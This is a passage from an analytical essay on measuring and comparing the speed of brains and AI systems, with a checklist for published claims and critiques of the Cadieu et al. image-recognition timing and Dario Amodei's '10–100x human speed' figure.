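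FLOP/s is at best a rough measure of total output. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) separates the number of AI individuals from the amount of cognitive work they do. Counting basic operations avoids having to decide whether two copies of a model are one individual or two, but it requires estimates of what a given number of operations achieves and how much of the time the hardware is busy. Counting finished reports or working programs requires neither estimate, though someone has to check their quality.

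FLOP/s is more relevant to brain emulation, but the amount required depends heavily on the level of detail. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates run from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10<sup>43</sup>, for one that follows single molecules. Memory and communication can also limit an emulation. Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step because he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapse strengths.

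Existing simulations show that a FLOP/s figure alone is a poor predictor of speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, with 68 billion simple neurons. It ran on a Japanese supercomputer capable of about 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, 11 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a whole brain's tasks, yet one simulated second took 578 real seconds. A later model of the whole brain, with 86 billion neurons on a cluster of 14,012 GPUs, ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time at the firing rates its developers tested. These results don't refute Carlsmith's estimate, because neither model comes close to reproducing human thought and the estimate assumes efficient software and enough memory.

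### A checklist for published claims

Seven questions catch most of the errors in claims about the speed of brains and machines:

1. Does each number measure latency, throughput, serial rate or task time?
2. Do both sides use the same quantity, with comparable units?
3. Does either number come from a batch, or from many copies working in parallel?
4. When does the timing start and stop, and does it include hidden reasoning, failed attempts and waiting?
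5. Do both sides reach the same standard?
6. Which model, hardware, settings and date does the number apply to?
7. What measurement would show that the claim is wrong?

### Sixty-five milliseconds per image

Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, showed 1,960 pictures to monkeys and to image-recognition networks. The best networks separated the seven categories of object about as well as the neurons recorded in the monkeys' temporal lobes. A supplement roughly compares their speeds. One network processed a batch of 128 images in 8.4 seconds on a GPU, or 65 milliseconds per image. This is less than the 100 milliseconds for which the monkeys, and the people in one test, saw each picture, so Cadieu and colleagues conclude that such networks could probably respond faster than monkeys or people.

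The first three questions on the checklist reveal the problem. The 65 milliseconds comes from dividing the time for a batch by the number of images, so it is a throughput of about 15 images a second, expressed as time per image. If all the results came out when the batch finished, each image had a latency of 8.4 seconds. That is about 29 times as long as the 280 to 300 milliseconds people typically take to respond in simple recognition tasks.

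The latency for a single image was probably much shorter than 8.4 seconds, but it is unlikely to have been less than 65 milliseconds, because running all 128 images one at a time would then have been faster than running them as a batch. The GPU could therefore have been either faster or slower than a person on a single image.

The 100 milliseconds on the other side of the comparison is how long the picture stayed on the screen, not how long the brain took to process it, since the brain keeps working on a picture after it disappears. The same supplement gives better figures for latency. Neurons in the monkeys' temporal lobes typically start to respond after 70 to 100 milliseconds, and monkeys answer after 230 to 250.

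The paper also allows a fairer comparison of throughput. Cadieu and colleagues cite a finding that neurons in high-level visual areas convey information fastest when a new picture appears every 56 milliseconds, or about 18 a second. The GPU processed 15 a second, so the brain was slightly faster. Even this comparison is rough, because the rate that conveys the most information per second isn't necessarily the one that gives the best accuracy per picture.

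The remaining questions raise smaller problems. The GPU's time leaves out capturing the image and moving data around the computer, as Cadieu and colleagues acknowledge, while a person's response time includes the eye and the hand. People were also more accurate, at 85% compared with 77% for the networks, and would probably have done better still if they had been trained on labelled examples, as the networks were. A proper test would give the machine one image at a time, start the clock when the image appears, and use a network that is as accurate as people.

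### Ten to a hundred times human speed

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future "powerful AI" that could take in information and generate actions at "roughly 10–100x human speed", though slow software or the physical world might hold it back. The quoted speed could refer to how fast the AI reads and writes, or to how quickly it finishes a task.

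He took the definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and clarified the quantity in a footnote there. He wrote that AI systems of the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, which is 10 to 100 times as fast as people. This implies that people take 20 to 200 seconds to read a page and about 3 to 33 minutes to write one. Those times are reasonable, so the claim holds up for reading and writing.

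According to the same footnote, larger models had slowed AI down about as much as better chips had sped it up. This still roughly fits ordinary services. At 50 to 100 tokens a second, a 500-word page takes 7 to 13 seconds.

Other settings give very different ratios. At the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI announced for its Ultrafast service, the page would take under a second, more than 200 times faster than the quicker human time. But with a wait as long as Claude Fable 5.2's at its "max" setting, the page would take about four minutes, which is slightly slower than the quicker human time and about eight times faster than the slower one. A claim about AI speed therefore needs to specify the service and the amount of reasoning.

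*The Adolescence of Technology* gives two more figures: AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and a country of such AIs could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If all the figures measured the same thing, they would conflict. They could be compatible if "hundreds" refers to writing speed and "ten" to decisions that involve some waiting, but Amodei doesn't define a cognitive action, so readers can't check the second figure.

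He does keep speed separate from the number of copies, which he puts in the millions. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, also gives a unit, so readers can check its claim. It predicts about a million copies, each running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. The total throughput would be 500 million words a second, and each copy would need about 670 tokens a second, less than Ultrafast's top speed. The forecast also implies that people think at 10 words a second. Compared with an expert typist's two words a second, each copy would be 250 times as fast.

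Counting time off can also change the ratio. Suppose an AI works without a break and finishes a 40-hour job in 4 hours, while a person takes a full week. It is correct to say that the AI is 10 times as fast in working time or 42 times as fast in calendar time, since a week has 168 hours including nights and weekends.

Experimenters could test Amodei's figure as a claim about research by timing people and a model on the hardest projects that both can finish to the same standard. If the median ratio of working times fell outside 10 to 100, the claim would be wrong for those projects and that model, whatever the model's token rate. The emergency-diagnosis ratios fall within his range, but those tasks took people minutes rather than the months that research takes.
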